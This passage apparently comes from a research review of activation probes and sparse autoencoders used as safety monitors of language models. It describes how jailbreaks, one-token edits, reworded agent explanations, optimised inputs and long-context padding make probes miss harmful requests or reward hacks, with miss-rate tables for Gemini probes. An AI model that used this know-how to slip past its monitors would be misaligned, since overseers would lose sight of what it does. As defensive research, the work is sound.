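A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, the vocabulary has three tokens at 0, 1 and 3, and the score peaks at 0.4. The nearest token is 0, where the score might already have dropped below the threshold. But the score could rise above the threshold again at 3, and trying all three tokens would reveal this. Knowing the best point in continuous space does little to locate the best token, because a network's score can rise and fall many times between them.

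A failure to convert an edit into text is evidence about the conversion method, but only weak evidence about whether such a text exists. Mishra and colleagues also converted steered activations to the nearest tokens, and the resulting prompts didn't produce the steered response. They rightly caution that easy steering isn't evidence that prompts can exploit the same weakness, but their failed conversion doesn't prove that prompts can't. One working text would prove that they can, while a developer would need a certificate or an exhaustive search to rule out every text.

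The jump from 0.003 to 0.877 shows that one real token can move this probe's score a long way, but not that one token can hide a real hack. The score moved from clean to hack, which is a false alarm rather than a miss, and the sequence was artificial and recorded no real work.

The other reason is that the probe takes its input from a separate encoder, not from the monitored model. The encoder plays no part in the agent's behaviour, so changing the probe's score needn't change that behaviour, whereas it might if the probe used the agent's own activations. The encoder is also tiny by current standards, and the researchers trained it from scratch on a laptop, using 5,689 trajectories. A large language model's activations might be harder to move with one token, but this experiment doesn't test that.

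### Rewriting the record of a real hack

Belenky and colleagues ran a more realistic evasion test on 30 trajectories containing real hacks that the probe had caught. They had a language model rewrite the agent's explanations in a neutral technical tone and leave every command unchanged, so the hacks stayed the same. The probe still caught 23 of the 30, but its average probability fell from 0.891 to 0.617.

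The probe missed 23% of the hacks it had previously caught. With only 30 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 42%. The test was also static, because the rewriting model got no feedback from the probe. An adaptive attacker would probably evade the probe more often.

The encoder had learned to rely mostly on the words around the agent's commands, which helps to explain the misses. When the researchers removed the agent's explanations and kept its commands and their results, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.621. A new encoder trained without the explanations reached 0.763, so the commands do carry some information about hacking. Removing or shuffling the markers that separate commands from explanations lowered the AUROC by at most 0.005.

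The score here depends on explanations that can change while the commands stay the same, much as a linear probe can give weight to features that the model's output doesn't depend on. The parallel isn't exact, since in a live agent the explanations come before the commands and may influence them. The researchers rewrote the record afterwards, so they didn't test whether an agent that explained itself in neutral terms would still carry out the hack.

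### One-token changes and sparse autoencoders

The same text can also leave one reading of a model's activations almost untouched while badly disturbing another. This is what happened when researchers compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, which may have more than 100,000 entries. Researchers call these items features, and hope that each one matches a concept a person can name, such as theft or sport. If h is the activation, the autoencoder computes

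z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

and reconstructs the activation as W_dec z + b_dec. The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned in training. The function φ sets most entries of z to zero, and the entries that remain are the active features. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples, which makes it attractive as a monitor for concepts that nobody thought to label.

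In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attack could change a text's active features by replacing one token or adding one at the end. They used Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B with four kinds of short text: harmful and harmless instructions, news headlines, film reviews, and sentences about art or science. Their main measure was overlap, the share of the most active features that two texts have in common.

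One token was usually enough to reduce a text's overlap with its original version to between 20% and 30%. When the researchers tried to make a text resemble an unrelated one, they nearly doubled its overlap with that text. They could switch more than 60% of the individual features they selected, and about 90% when trying to turn features off. They consistently failed to activate the features that were least active to begin with. Li and colleagues think many of these are dead features, which no input activates.

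Some of this instability occurs without an attack. In a control where GPT-4.1-mini replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap with the original's top features fell to between 66% and 73%, though the deliberate changes clearly reduced it more. But the synonyms didn't switch any of the individually selected features, so a monitor that tracks one well-chosen feature may be much steadier under ordinary rewording than one that compares whole sets.

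*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points to a mechanism for this fragility in autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring features. Suppose k is 2 and three features score 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. If a new wording raises the third score to 3.2, the third feature replaces the second, and the overlap falls to 50% although the activation has barely changed. A linear probe doesn't select features this way, so a small shift in the activation changes its classification only if the score was already close to the threshold.

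Li and colleagues' results for linear probes fit this explanation. They trained probes on the same models' activations to recognise each text's broad topic, such as whether an instruction was harmful, and ran each probe on 600 of the altered texts. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the false negative rate rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. For harmful instructions, the rises were 2.3 points on Gemma2-2B, 0.8 on Gemma2-9B and 0 on Llama3-8B.

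These small rises are encouraging for probes, but they come from a static test. The researchers chose each token for its effect on the sparse autoencoder and did not look for the token that would most reduce the probe's score. The probes also had an easy task, since each dataset contrasted two quite different kinds of text. In the reward-hacking experiment, where the researchers did search against the probe, one token was enough to change its classification.

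Li and colleagues conclude that their changes leave the language model largely undisturbed. The probe results support this for one broad property of each text. The researchers checked the model's own output only informally, by reading its summaries of the original and altered texts. The summaries sometimes differed, though they rarely mentioned the inserted token. The researchers didn't measure whether a model that would have answered a harmful request still gave the same help after the change. Some replacements also removed a verb or another word that the request needed, so the altered request didn't always mean the same thing.

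Someone who can write a whole prompt can change much more than one token. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared several ordinary alterations on 1,000 prompts. Adding context or wrapping the prompt in other text changed the set of active features more than adding stray punctuation or substituting a word did. Jailbreaks often surround a request with a lot of other text, so single-token tests may underestimate how far jailbreaks move a model's activations.

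### Moving an edit to another model

A proof by Gupta and colleagues suggests that an edit made for one model usually won't work on another. They then tested this on real networks.

The researchers started with ten ResNet18 image classifiers that were trained on the same images and differed only in the random seed. Each classified about 95% of images correctly. The researchers looked for a single change that would make a classifier put images of one class into another class of their choice. When they changed the pixels, the attack worked about as well or slightly less well on classifiers they hadn't used to develop it. When they changed the activations at one of four layers, the attack mostly failed on those other classifiers.

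A larger edit worked better on the original classifier but no better on the new ones, and developing the edit on up to seven classifiers at once didn't seem to help. Edits at the earliest layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks' internal coordinates had not diverged much there. Since the ten networks differed only in their seeds, the failures suggest that retraining with a new seed is enough to defeat most edits.

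For language models, Gupta and colleagues used a soft prompt, a sequence of 80 freely chosen vectors placed before the embeddings of the user's request. The vectors fit only models with activations of the same length, so they grouped eight models by activation length (2,048, 4,096 or 5,120 coordinates). They developed each soft prompt on one model and applied it to the others in its group. Another language model then rated how much harmful help each answer gave, on a scale from 1 to 5. Soft prompts that overcame the original model's refusals mostly had no effect on the other models.

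This evidence is weaker than the evidence on images. Even on the models they were made for, the soft prompts' success varied widely over five runs, and the researchers say that this limits their conclusions. They also didn't run a matching text attack on the eight models. For comparison, they cite Zou and colleagues, who found in 2023 that a text attack developed on the open model Vicuna also affected GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. Those were different models from an earlier generation, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of using text rather than vectors.

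Edits did transfer between closely related models. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved copies during training, for a total of 13 versions including the original. Soft prompts developed on one version consistently worked on others, often as well as on the version they came from. To see why, they gave the same 100 texts to pairs of models and compared the activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. The average was above 0.9 between fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 between separately developed models.

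A second measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment, separated the two groups less cleanly. It was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for separately developed models. This measure ignores rotations, so two networks can score highly even if their coordinates don't line up, as in the proof. If a developer fine-tunes an open-weight model and adds a probe, an edit found on the public version may still work on the modified one. However, someone who can only send prompts would still need a text that produces the edited activations.

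Li and colleagues' one-token changes to text also transferred between models, losing much of their effect on a different model's sparse autoencoder but still shifting its active features. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 vision-language models, which accept both images and text. They developed each text attack on two models and tried it on the other 14, with no image present. A single attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across the new models, and tended to be higher when the models were built on the same language model.

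Two earlier studies had found that image jailbreaks didn't transfer between vision-language models, even though users can send images as easily as text. In the models that Gupta and colleagues tested, a projector converts the encoded image into vectors that the language model processes alongside word embeddings. They found that different models' projectors produce very different vectors for the same image, so an image tuned to attack one model doesn't give another model the same vectors. When they edited the projector's output directly, the attack did transfer to other models.

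An image therefore acts much like an activation-space attack that an ordinary user can carry out. None of these experiments included a probe, but a probe on a model that accepts images has to work on every activation that images can produce, as well as those that text can produce.

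## Experiments with jailbreak prompts: whether a prompt that fools the model also fools the probe

Jailbreak prompts are text, so tests that use them avoid the main doubt about edited activations, which is whether any text could produce them. These tests leave open whether a prompt that gets past a model's refusal also gets past a probe.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

A jailbreak can stop a model from refusing without changing what the activations indicate about the harmfulness of the request, unless the model computes harm and refusal in the same way. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters do so.

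Chat models place a user's message inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the message. At the end of the message and again at the end of the template, Zhao and colleagues computed one average of the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for harmful requests that the model had answered. At the end of the message, these were mostly closer to the average for refused harmful requests, but at the end of the template, they were closer to the average for answered harmless ones. So the activations at the end of the message mainly reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the end of the template mainly reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

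An experiment with edited activations supports this. The researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model tended to answer yes when they shifted its activations along the harm direction, but still tended to answer no when they shifted them along the refusal direction.

They also tried three types of jailbreak: suffixes found by automated search, persuasive rewording and ready-made templates. Some of these lowered the refusal signal without removing the harm signal. Across the jailbreak methods, a detector based on the harm signal did as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a purpose-built external classifier. The harm signal barely changed when they fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests.

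Other jailbreaks do remove the harm signal, at least from the prompt. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm and refusal signals for three jailbreak methods on Llama-3.1-8B. DAN, which gives the model a persona, lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. PAIR, which rewrites the request, pushed the harm signal below zero while the refusal signal stayed high. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as programming, lowered both signals, and its prompts ended up close to harmless ones. A probe that looks for harm in the prompt would probably catch DAN and miss PAIR and CodeAttack. Under PAIR, the model complied even though the refusal signal was high, so evidently these two signals don't fully determine what the model does.

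The harm signal came back once the model started to answer. Early in the reply, the signal for DAN and PAIR resembled that for ordinary harmful answers, and the signal for CodeAttack fell between harmful and harmless. A probe that also covers the reply might therefore catch attacks that fool it on the prompt. But Chua and colleagues measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, and that token can't be chosen in deployment, where the attack isn't known in advance. By the time the signal returns, the model has also begun to write the harmful answer, which an external classifier could detect too.

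### Attention heads that attacks suppress, and heads that stay active

Each layer of a language model has a set of attention heads that work in parallel to move information between tokens. Each head adds a vector to the activation. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for heads whose harm-related output persists during a successful jailbreak.

They started from the refusal direction, which is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions at a middle layer. They traced this direction back through the model to measure how much each attention head contributes to it. They then compared harmless instructions, harmful requests that the model refused, and jailbreak versions of the same requests, which it answered. Out of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, only 176 gave usable pairs on Llama-3-8B and 378 on Llama-2-7B.

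Yin and colleagues measured how much the distributions of each head's scores overlapped, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), and kept the heads with an overlap below 0.5 between harmful and harmless instructions. On Llama-3-8B, 80 of these heads behaved much the same under a jailbreak as on the plain harmful request. Another 21, which they call adversarially compromised heads, had clearly lower scores under a jailbreak, and more than 60% of them were in the first four layers. The remaining 17, which they call safety-aligned heads, had higher scores and were mostly in layers 5 to 12. Llama-2-7B had 43, 20 and 19 heads of these three types, respectively.

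The signal persists under successful jailbreaks but is weaker. On plain harmful requests, the average strength of the middle-layer heads' contributions was 0.0086 on Llama-3-8B and 0.397 on Llama-2-7B. Under successful jailbreaks, it was 0.0062 (72% of the original) and 0.222 (56%). These percentages may overstate how much of the signal remains, because the measure ignores whether a contribution points towards refusal or away from it. An analysis of Llama-3-70B, based on only 40 successful jailbreaks, found the same two kinds of head, with 89% of the strength remaining.

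A head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so Yin and colleagues could divide its score between the original request and the jailbreak text around it. The original request contributed about equally to the scores of the compromised and safety-aligned heads. The jailbreak text lowered the compromised heads' scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the safety-aligned heads' scores by about as much. The researchers conclude that the model keeps a robust signal of harm. But because the jailbreak text itself raised the safety-aligned heads' scores, those heads may partly be detecting jailbreak wording rather than harm.

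### A detector built from the surviving signals

The detector that Yin and colleagues built isn't limited to safety-aligned heads. It uses every component of the model whose scores separate harmful from harmless instructions well, with an overlap below 0.3. For each component, it subtracts the mean score on harmless text and divides by the standard deviation, which gives a standardised score z. It then averages the m largest of these,

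Z = (sum of the m largest z) / m

and flags the prompt if Z exceeds a threshold.

Averaging only the largest scores gives some protection against an attack that suppresses only certain heads. Suppose a harmful request gives four heads the scores 3, 2, 2 and 1, and a jailbreak lowers the last two to −1. The mean of all four falls from 2 to 0.75, but the mean of the top two stays at 2.5. This matters more for some models than others, since the best m was 38 out of 952 components for Gemma-2-27B but 875 out of 1,055 for Llama-3-8B. Yin and colleagues call the method training-free because it doesn't optimise any weights, but it still uses labelled examples to choose the direction, the components, m and the threshold.

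They report results as F1 scores. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.8 has an F1 of 0.69. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting harmful prompts and one for detecting harmless ones.

The table gives macro-F1 on three benchmarks of jailbreak prompts. In each cell, the first number is the score for the model's own refusals, treated as flags, and the second is the detector's score. The table also includes two external classifiers, WildGuard and Llama Guard 4, for comparison.

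| Model | HarmBench-Adversarial | SALAD-Bench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.737 → 0.916 | 0.270 → 0.976 | 0.515 → 0.886 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.771 → 0.931 | 0.393 → 0.941 | 0.574 → 0.837 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.766 → 0.925 | 0.415 → 0.966 | 0.552 → 0.854 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.832 → 0.797 | 0.581 → 0.649 | 0.885 → 0.880 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.864 → 0.891 | 0.887 → 0.964 | 0.888 → 0.943 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.565 → 0.901 | 0.437 → 0.985 | 0.483 → 0.907 |
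| Qwen-14B | 0.666 → 0.929 | 0.322 → 0.986 | 0.606 → 0.884 |
| WildGuard | 0.922 | 0.970 | 0.978 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.852 | 0.664 | 0.696 |

On most of these models, prompts that fool the model usually don't fool the detector. Qwen-7B's score of 0.437 on SALAD-Bench means it refused only a small share of the harmful prompts. The detector's score of 0.985 means it missed at most about 3% of them, so it flagged nearly all the harmful prompts that the model didn't refuse.

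Llama-2-7B is the exception, because its detector did slightly worse than the model's own refusals on two of the three benchmarks, even though it was one of the two models whose heads the researchers had studied in detail. WildGuard also beat every version of the detector on WildJailbreak. Across all ten benchmarks, which include ordinary harmful prompts, only the Llama-3-8B version had a higher average than WildGuard (0.888 versus 0.880).

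The detector also raises many false alarms. Its Llama-3-8B version flagged 58% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't. The model itself refused 67% of them, so the detector was an improvement, but a developer still couldn't block every prompt it flags without rejecting many harmless ones. The study doesn't give separate results for each attack method. Chua and colleagues' three methods affected the harm signal very differently, so a high average could hide one method that usually evades the detector.

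### Traces of jailbreaks in early layers

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, also found that jailbreak prompts are easy to recognise from activations, and they compared detection across layers. Their eight models included three base models, trained only to predict text, and their instruction-tuned counterparts. They also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal behaviour removed, and Mamba, a model that doesn't use attention.

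For each layer, they stacked the activations of all the prompts into a three-dimensional block, with one axis for prompts, one for token positions and one for coordinates. They then approximated the block as a sum of 20 simple patterns. If X(n, t, i) is coordinate i at token t of prompt n, the approximation is

X(n, t, i) ≈ the sum over r from 1 to 20 of aᵣ(n) · bᵣ(t) · cᵣ(i)

A small classifier uses 20 numbers for each prompt n, a₁(n) to a₂₀(n), to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis report consistently high F1 scores on all eight models, starting in the early layers. The classifier worked on the attention output as well as on the full activations. The average size of the activations was broadly similar for the two kinds of prompt, with differences only in particular layers and positions.

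The researchers take this as a sign that the model encodes adversarial intent soon after the text enters it. A simpler explanation is that the classifier detects wording. The jailbreaks in their dataset are mostly personas, role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules, which share a recognisable vocabulary. Base models aren't trained to refuse requests, so good detection in their early layers suggests that the classifier doesn't depend on a judgement acquired in safety training. The study doesn't report a comparison with a classifier based only on the words, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. The dataset also contained no jailbreaks produced by automated search, and the researchers didn't test the classifier on any type of attack left out of training.

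### Attack types missing from the training data

Kirch, Field and Casper did leave attack types out in an earlier study, *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), with discouraging results. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, recorded which attempts succeeded on Gemma-7B-IT, and trained probes to predict success from the activations at the end of the prompt.

A linear probe was right 93% of the time on new prompts from attack methods it had seen in training. For each of the nine most successful methods, the researchers then trained a linear probe on all the other methods and tested it on that one. The average accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. A small neural network scored 87% on familiar methods and 59% on unfamiliar ones. On some of the omitted methods, the probes did worse than guessing. Plots of the activations showed that prompts clustered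 by attack method, so a rule that fits one cluster may not fit another.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on five models in an expanded version of their paper. Mean accuracy on jailbreak methods left out of training was typically below 70%, and many probes again did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, where the probes transferred consistently better. They conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt.

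This doesn't necessarily contradict Yin and colleagues' results, because the two groups were trying to detect different things. Every prompt in the 2024 dataset contained a harmful request, so a perfect detector of harm would have flagged all of them and couldn't have predicted which would succeed. Conversely, a probe that can't predict whether an unfamiliar jailbreak will succeed might still detect that the request inside it is harmful.

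Detecting an attack's style is a different task from detecting a harmful request. Suppose activations had two coordinates, the first equal to 1 for harmful requests and the second equal to 1 for text in the style of a known jailbreak. If a developer trains a probe on harmful jailbreaks, at (1, 1), and ordinary harmless prompts, at (0, 0), either coordinate separates the classes perfectly. A probe with w = (1, 1) and b = −1 gives them scores of 1 and −1. But a harmful request in an unfamiliar style, at (1, 0), and a harmless request in the jailbreak style, at (0, 1), both get a score of 0, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.5. If the probe flags only probabilities above 0.5, it misses the harmful request, and lowering the threshold to 0.49 would make it flag both. A developer who tested the probe only on the two original kinds of prompt would not discover this problem.

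The distinction fits much of the evidence. Yin and colleagues chose their components by comparing plain harmful requests with harmless ones, so that choice couldn't have favoured the style of any particular jailbreak. Their detector still recognised many jailbreaks, which is expected if it detects harm. Kadali and Papalexakis trained their classifier directly on jailbreaks and harmless prompts, so it could have relied on style alone. Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest that there is a harm signal that some jailbreaks don't change.

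It doesn't explain everything, though. The jailbreak text, rather than the harmful request, caused the extra activation in the safety-aligned heads, so Yin and colleagues' detector may also respond to style. PAIR and CodeAttack lowered the harm signal itself, so even a probe that detected only harm could miss them. The choice of layer may account for part of the difference. Chua and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and diverged in later layers. Yin and colleagues took their direction from layer 12 of the closely related Llama-3-8B, where a single direction probably captures both signals. Prompts that remove only one of the signals from a late layer may still be detectable there, but neither group tested this.

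A clearer test would use both harmful and harmless requests, each with and without jailbreak wording. The WildJailbreak dataset contains all four combinations. A developer would also need to leave whole families of attack out of training and report the false negative rate for each family, along with the false positive rate on harmless requests in jailbreak wording.

### Probes and text classifiers on a model's reasoning

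Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so a monitor can use that reasoning as well as the prompt. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested whether the text of this reasoning or the activations behind it better predict an unsafe answer. They used five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which other developers had fine-tuned on reasoning data. This fine-tuning had weakened the models' refusals, so harmful requests often got harmful answers even without a jailbreak.

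The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning, compressed to 50 numbers. Chan and colleagues compared it with methods that read the text, including GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task, and classifiers trained to recognise harmful content. They report F1 multiplied by 100. In their study, F1 measures how well a method finds the safe answers, which were usually the minority.

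On the s1.1-7B model, the probe scored 69.1 on StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful prompts, compared with 52.1 for the best text method. On two other sets of prompts, the probe led by 19.1 and 8.7 points. On StrongReject with the other four models, its lead ranged from 5.6 to 12.3 points. Its average lead over all seven comparisons was about 11 points.

The probe's lead depends partly on the measure. Chan and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds. By that measure, the best text classifier beat the probe slightly on one of the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and by 61.1 to 54.2 on the other. On those two models, the probe's higher F1 may come from a better threshold rather than a better signal.

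People also did worse than the probe. Seven computer science graduate students read the reasoning for 60 cases, and those who had first studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. In interviews, the students appeared to have relied on irrelevant features such as the length of the reasoning. A probe trained on the same 100 examples had the highest F1 of all the methods compared, including GPT-4.1.

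The reasoning text can mislead partly because it doesn't always match the answer. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that the request was illegal and that it shouldn't help, then gave harmful instructions anyway. In other cases, the reasoning contained harmful material but the model then refused. A classifier that looks for harmful content in the reasoning gets both kinds of case wrong. The probe was trained to predict what the model did next, so it could learn whatever in the activations predicts the answer, even when the reasoning text suggested the opposite.

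The probe also gave some early warning. Its F1 was about 50 before the reasoning began and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 at the end, so stopping a model early would mean accepting more mistakes from the probe.

Like the 2024 probes, this one predicts whether the model will comply, not whether the request is harmful. Chan and colleagues tested it on unseen prompts but didn't hold out an attack method from training, so their results don't show whether it would lose accuracy on a new method, as Kirch and colleagues' probes did. Chan and colleagues also note that the activations may correlate with the answer without causing it.

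### Attackers who know about the probe

All the detection results above come from static tests, which used prompts designed to get past the model's refusal, so any effect on the probe was incidental.

Suppose 100 prompts all get harmful help from a model, and a probe flags 95 of them. Its recall on this static test is 95%. But an attacker who can find out which prompts the probe flags will use one of the other five, so its recall against that attacker is zero. The static figure is still informative about people who copy old jailbreaks from the internet, and there may be many of them. It is a poor guide to the probe's recall against a persistent attacker, particularly since PAIR and CodeAttack removed most of the harm signal from the prompt without being designed to. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., ICLR 2026) reported that inputs optimised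 against a known probe could drive its recall to near zero while the harmful output largely persisted.

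## Google DeepMind's offline tests of probes for Gemini

A prompt can get past a probe even when the model's activations still show that the request is harmful. The probe has to combine thousands of token scores into one, and some ways of doing this miss a short harmful passage in a long text. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues published tests that show this on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes screen prompts for requests to help with cyberattacks. Such requests closely resemble questions from people who defend computer systems, and somewhat resemble ordinary coding questions, so a probe can't just flag everything about security.

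### Training on some kinds of prompt and testing on others

The researchers trained the probes on 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks, in which the user starts with innocent questions and becomes explicitly malicious over several messages. They trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting weights, then used a separate validation set to choose the best of the 100 and set its threshold.

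The final test used nine further sets of prompts that did not overlap with the training or validation data. Four sets were harmless: ordinary coding prompts, security questions that resemble attacks, multi-turn conversations about security, and very long coding prompts. The other five contained short attacks, multi-turn attacks, attacks in very long prompts, existing jailbreaks, and attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them. The training data contained no long prompts, jailbreaks or rewritten attacks.

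The prompts from ordinary traffic came from one Google product for training and from another for validation and testing. None of the harmless prompts in the validation set were about coding, while all of those in the test set were. This makes the test harder than the usual test on a random split of a single dataset.

To set the threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of the error rates on the validation sets,

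(sum of wᵢeᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ)

where eᵢ is the error rate on set i. The weight wᵢ is 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for false negatives, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. One extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic therefore costs as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The researchers chose these weights because real attacks are rare and they almost never want to flag an ordinary prompt.

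For example, suppose one threshold flags 0.2% of ordinary prompts and misses 20% of attacks, while a lower one flags 1% and misses 10%. The weighted error is (50 × 0.2 + 5 × 20) / 55 = 2.0% for the first and (50 × 1 + 5 × 10) / 55 = 1.8% for the second, so the lower threshold is slightly better by this measure.

### Five ways to combine token scores

If sⱼ is the score of token j in a text of n tokens, the simplest aggregation rule is the mean:

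(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The exponential average gives recent tokens more weight. It starts at E₀ = 0 and updates after every token,

Eⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)Eⱼ₋₁

with α = 0.5, so each token counts half as much as the one after it. The text's score is the highest value that Eⱼ reaches. This probe uses the same kind of weights as the mean probe, because the researchers train it with the mean and change the rule only afterwards.

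An attention probe learns how much each token should count. A small neural network first turns each activation into a shorter vector yⱼ. One learned vector, v, then gives the token's score, and another, q, gives its importance. The text's score is

(sum of e^(q·yⱼ) × v·yⱼ) / (sum of e^(q·yⱼ))

where both sums run over all tokens. This looks expensive to recompute each time a token arrives, but the probe can keep a running average and needs to store only two numbers for it.

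The maximum rule takes the highest token score. Kramár and colleagues developed a version called MultiMax, which takes the highest token score for each of several vectors v and adds up these scores.

The last rule averages the scores in every window of consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. With a window of ten tokens, the score is

the highest value, over all t, of (sₜ₋₉ + … + sₜ) / 10

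McKenzie and colleagues introduced this rule for activation probes. Kramár and colleagues combined it with attention, which gives the important tokens in each window more weight, and chose the combined version for most of their further experiments. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* describes a variant from Anthropic that replaces the final maximum with a weighted average over windows.

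The rule for combining token scores can determine whether a probe flags a prompt. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt contain a harmful request and score +5 each, while the other 990 score −1 each. The mean is (10 × 5 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.94, so a probe that flags mean scores above 0 lets the prompt pass. A rolling-window probe with the same threshold flags it, because the ten-token window that covers the request averages +5.

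The table adds the other rules and two more prompts. One has the same request in a million tokens, and the other is harmless but has one stray token that scores +5. For the attention rule, each +5 token is assumed to count 50 times as much as any other token.

| Aggregation rule | 10-token request in 1,000 tokens | 10-token request in 1,000,000 tokens | One stray token in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
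| Mean | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Attention | 1.01 | −1.00 | −0.71 |
| Exponential average | 4.99 | 4.99 | 2.00 |
| Maximum | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Ten-token window, plain average | 5.00 | 5.00 | −0.40 |

The request's ten tokens have the same scores in both attack prompts. The extra text changes only how the aggregation rule uses those scores, but that is enough for the mean to miss both prompts and the attention rule to miss the longer one. So a text can defeat the aggregation rule while its activations still contain the signal. A developer who sees such a miss might wrongly conclude that the attacker had hidden the request from the model's internal representation.

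The last column shows the opposite risk, that a single stray token gets a harmless prompt flagged. The exponential average and the maximum both make this mistake. The plain window doesn't, because the other nine tokens pull its average down. Adding attention weakens this protection. If the stray token gets 50 times the weight of each neighbour, the window's average rises to 4.08.

### Attacks in very long prompts

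The long prompts in the test were mostly harmless code, often more than 900,000 tokens, which is close to Gemini's input limit. The next table gives false negative rates for five detectors. The last is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, used as an external classifier with a fixed instruction to judge the prompt.

| Detector | Short attacks | Long-context attacks | Existing jailbreaks | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
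| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, exponential average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 2.95% | 14.15% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Selected rolling-window probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

The mean probe missed 14% of short attacks and nearly every long one. With the exponential average, a linear probe trained the same way missed under 2% of the long ones. The probes' different thresholds account for some of the difference, but the second probe could hardly have caught so many long attacks if the activations had lost the signal.

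The attention probe's results support the same explanation. It did well on short attacks but missed 88% of the long ones. When the researchers also trained an attention probe on long prompts, it missed only 1.34%. That training cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations of such long texts don't fit in the memory of Google's training chips. The selected probe missed 3.03% after training only on short prompts, which is the study's main practical result.

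The selected probe's 3.03% miss rate on long-context attacks is probably based on few prompts, because the researchers discarded most of their long attacks for containing requests that matched ones in the training data. The five long-context rates in the table all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 231, so the probe apparently missed seven. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.5% and 6%.

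External classifiers can also miss a short harmful passage in a long text. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, missed 55% of the long-context attacks but only 11% of the short ones. *LongGuard* (2026) found a likely mechanism in six other text classifiers. As the harmless text around the harmful passage grew, the passage received a smaller share of attention at the point where the classifier produced its classification. When the study repeated the passage to remove this dilution, the passage's share was higher at 32,000 tokens than at about 250, so length alone wasn't the cause.

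Dilution is easier to fix in the mean probe than inside a classifier's own attention, because in the mean probe it happens in a single line of arithmetic after the model has run, and a developer can change that line without retraining the model.

### The price in false positives

A rule that uses the highest token score in a text is more likely to raise a false alarm as the text gets longer. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others. A 1,000-token prompt then has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. For a 900,000-token prompt, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000, or about 59%. Real tokens aren't independent, but the test results show the same tendency.

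| Detector | Ordinary coding prompts | Security questions | Multi-turn security conversations | Long coding prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 11.41% | 8.20% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, exponential average | 1.01% | 16.78% | 75.41% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.07% | 3.28% | 0.0% |
| Selected rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 11.48% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 19.67% | 0.7% |

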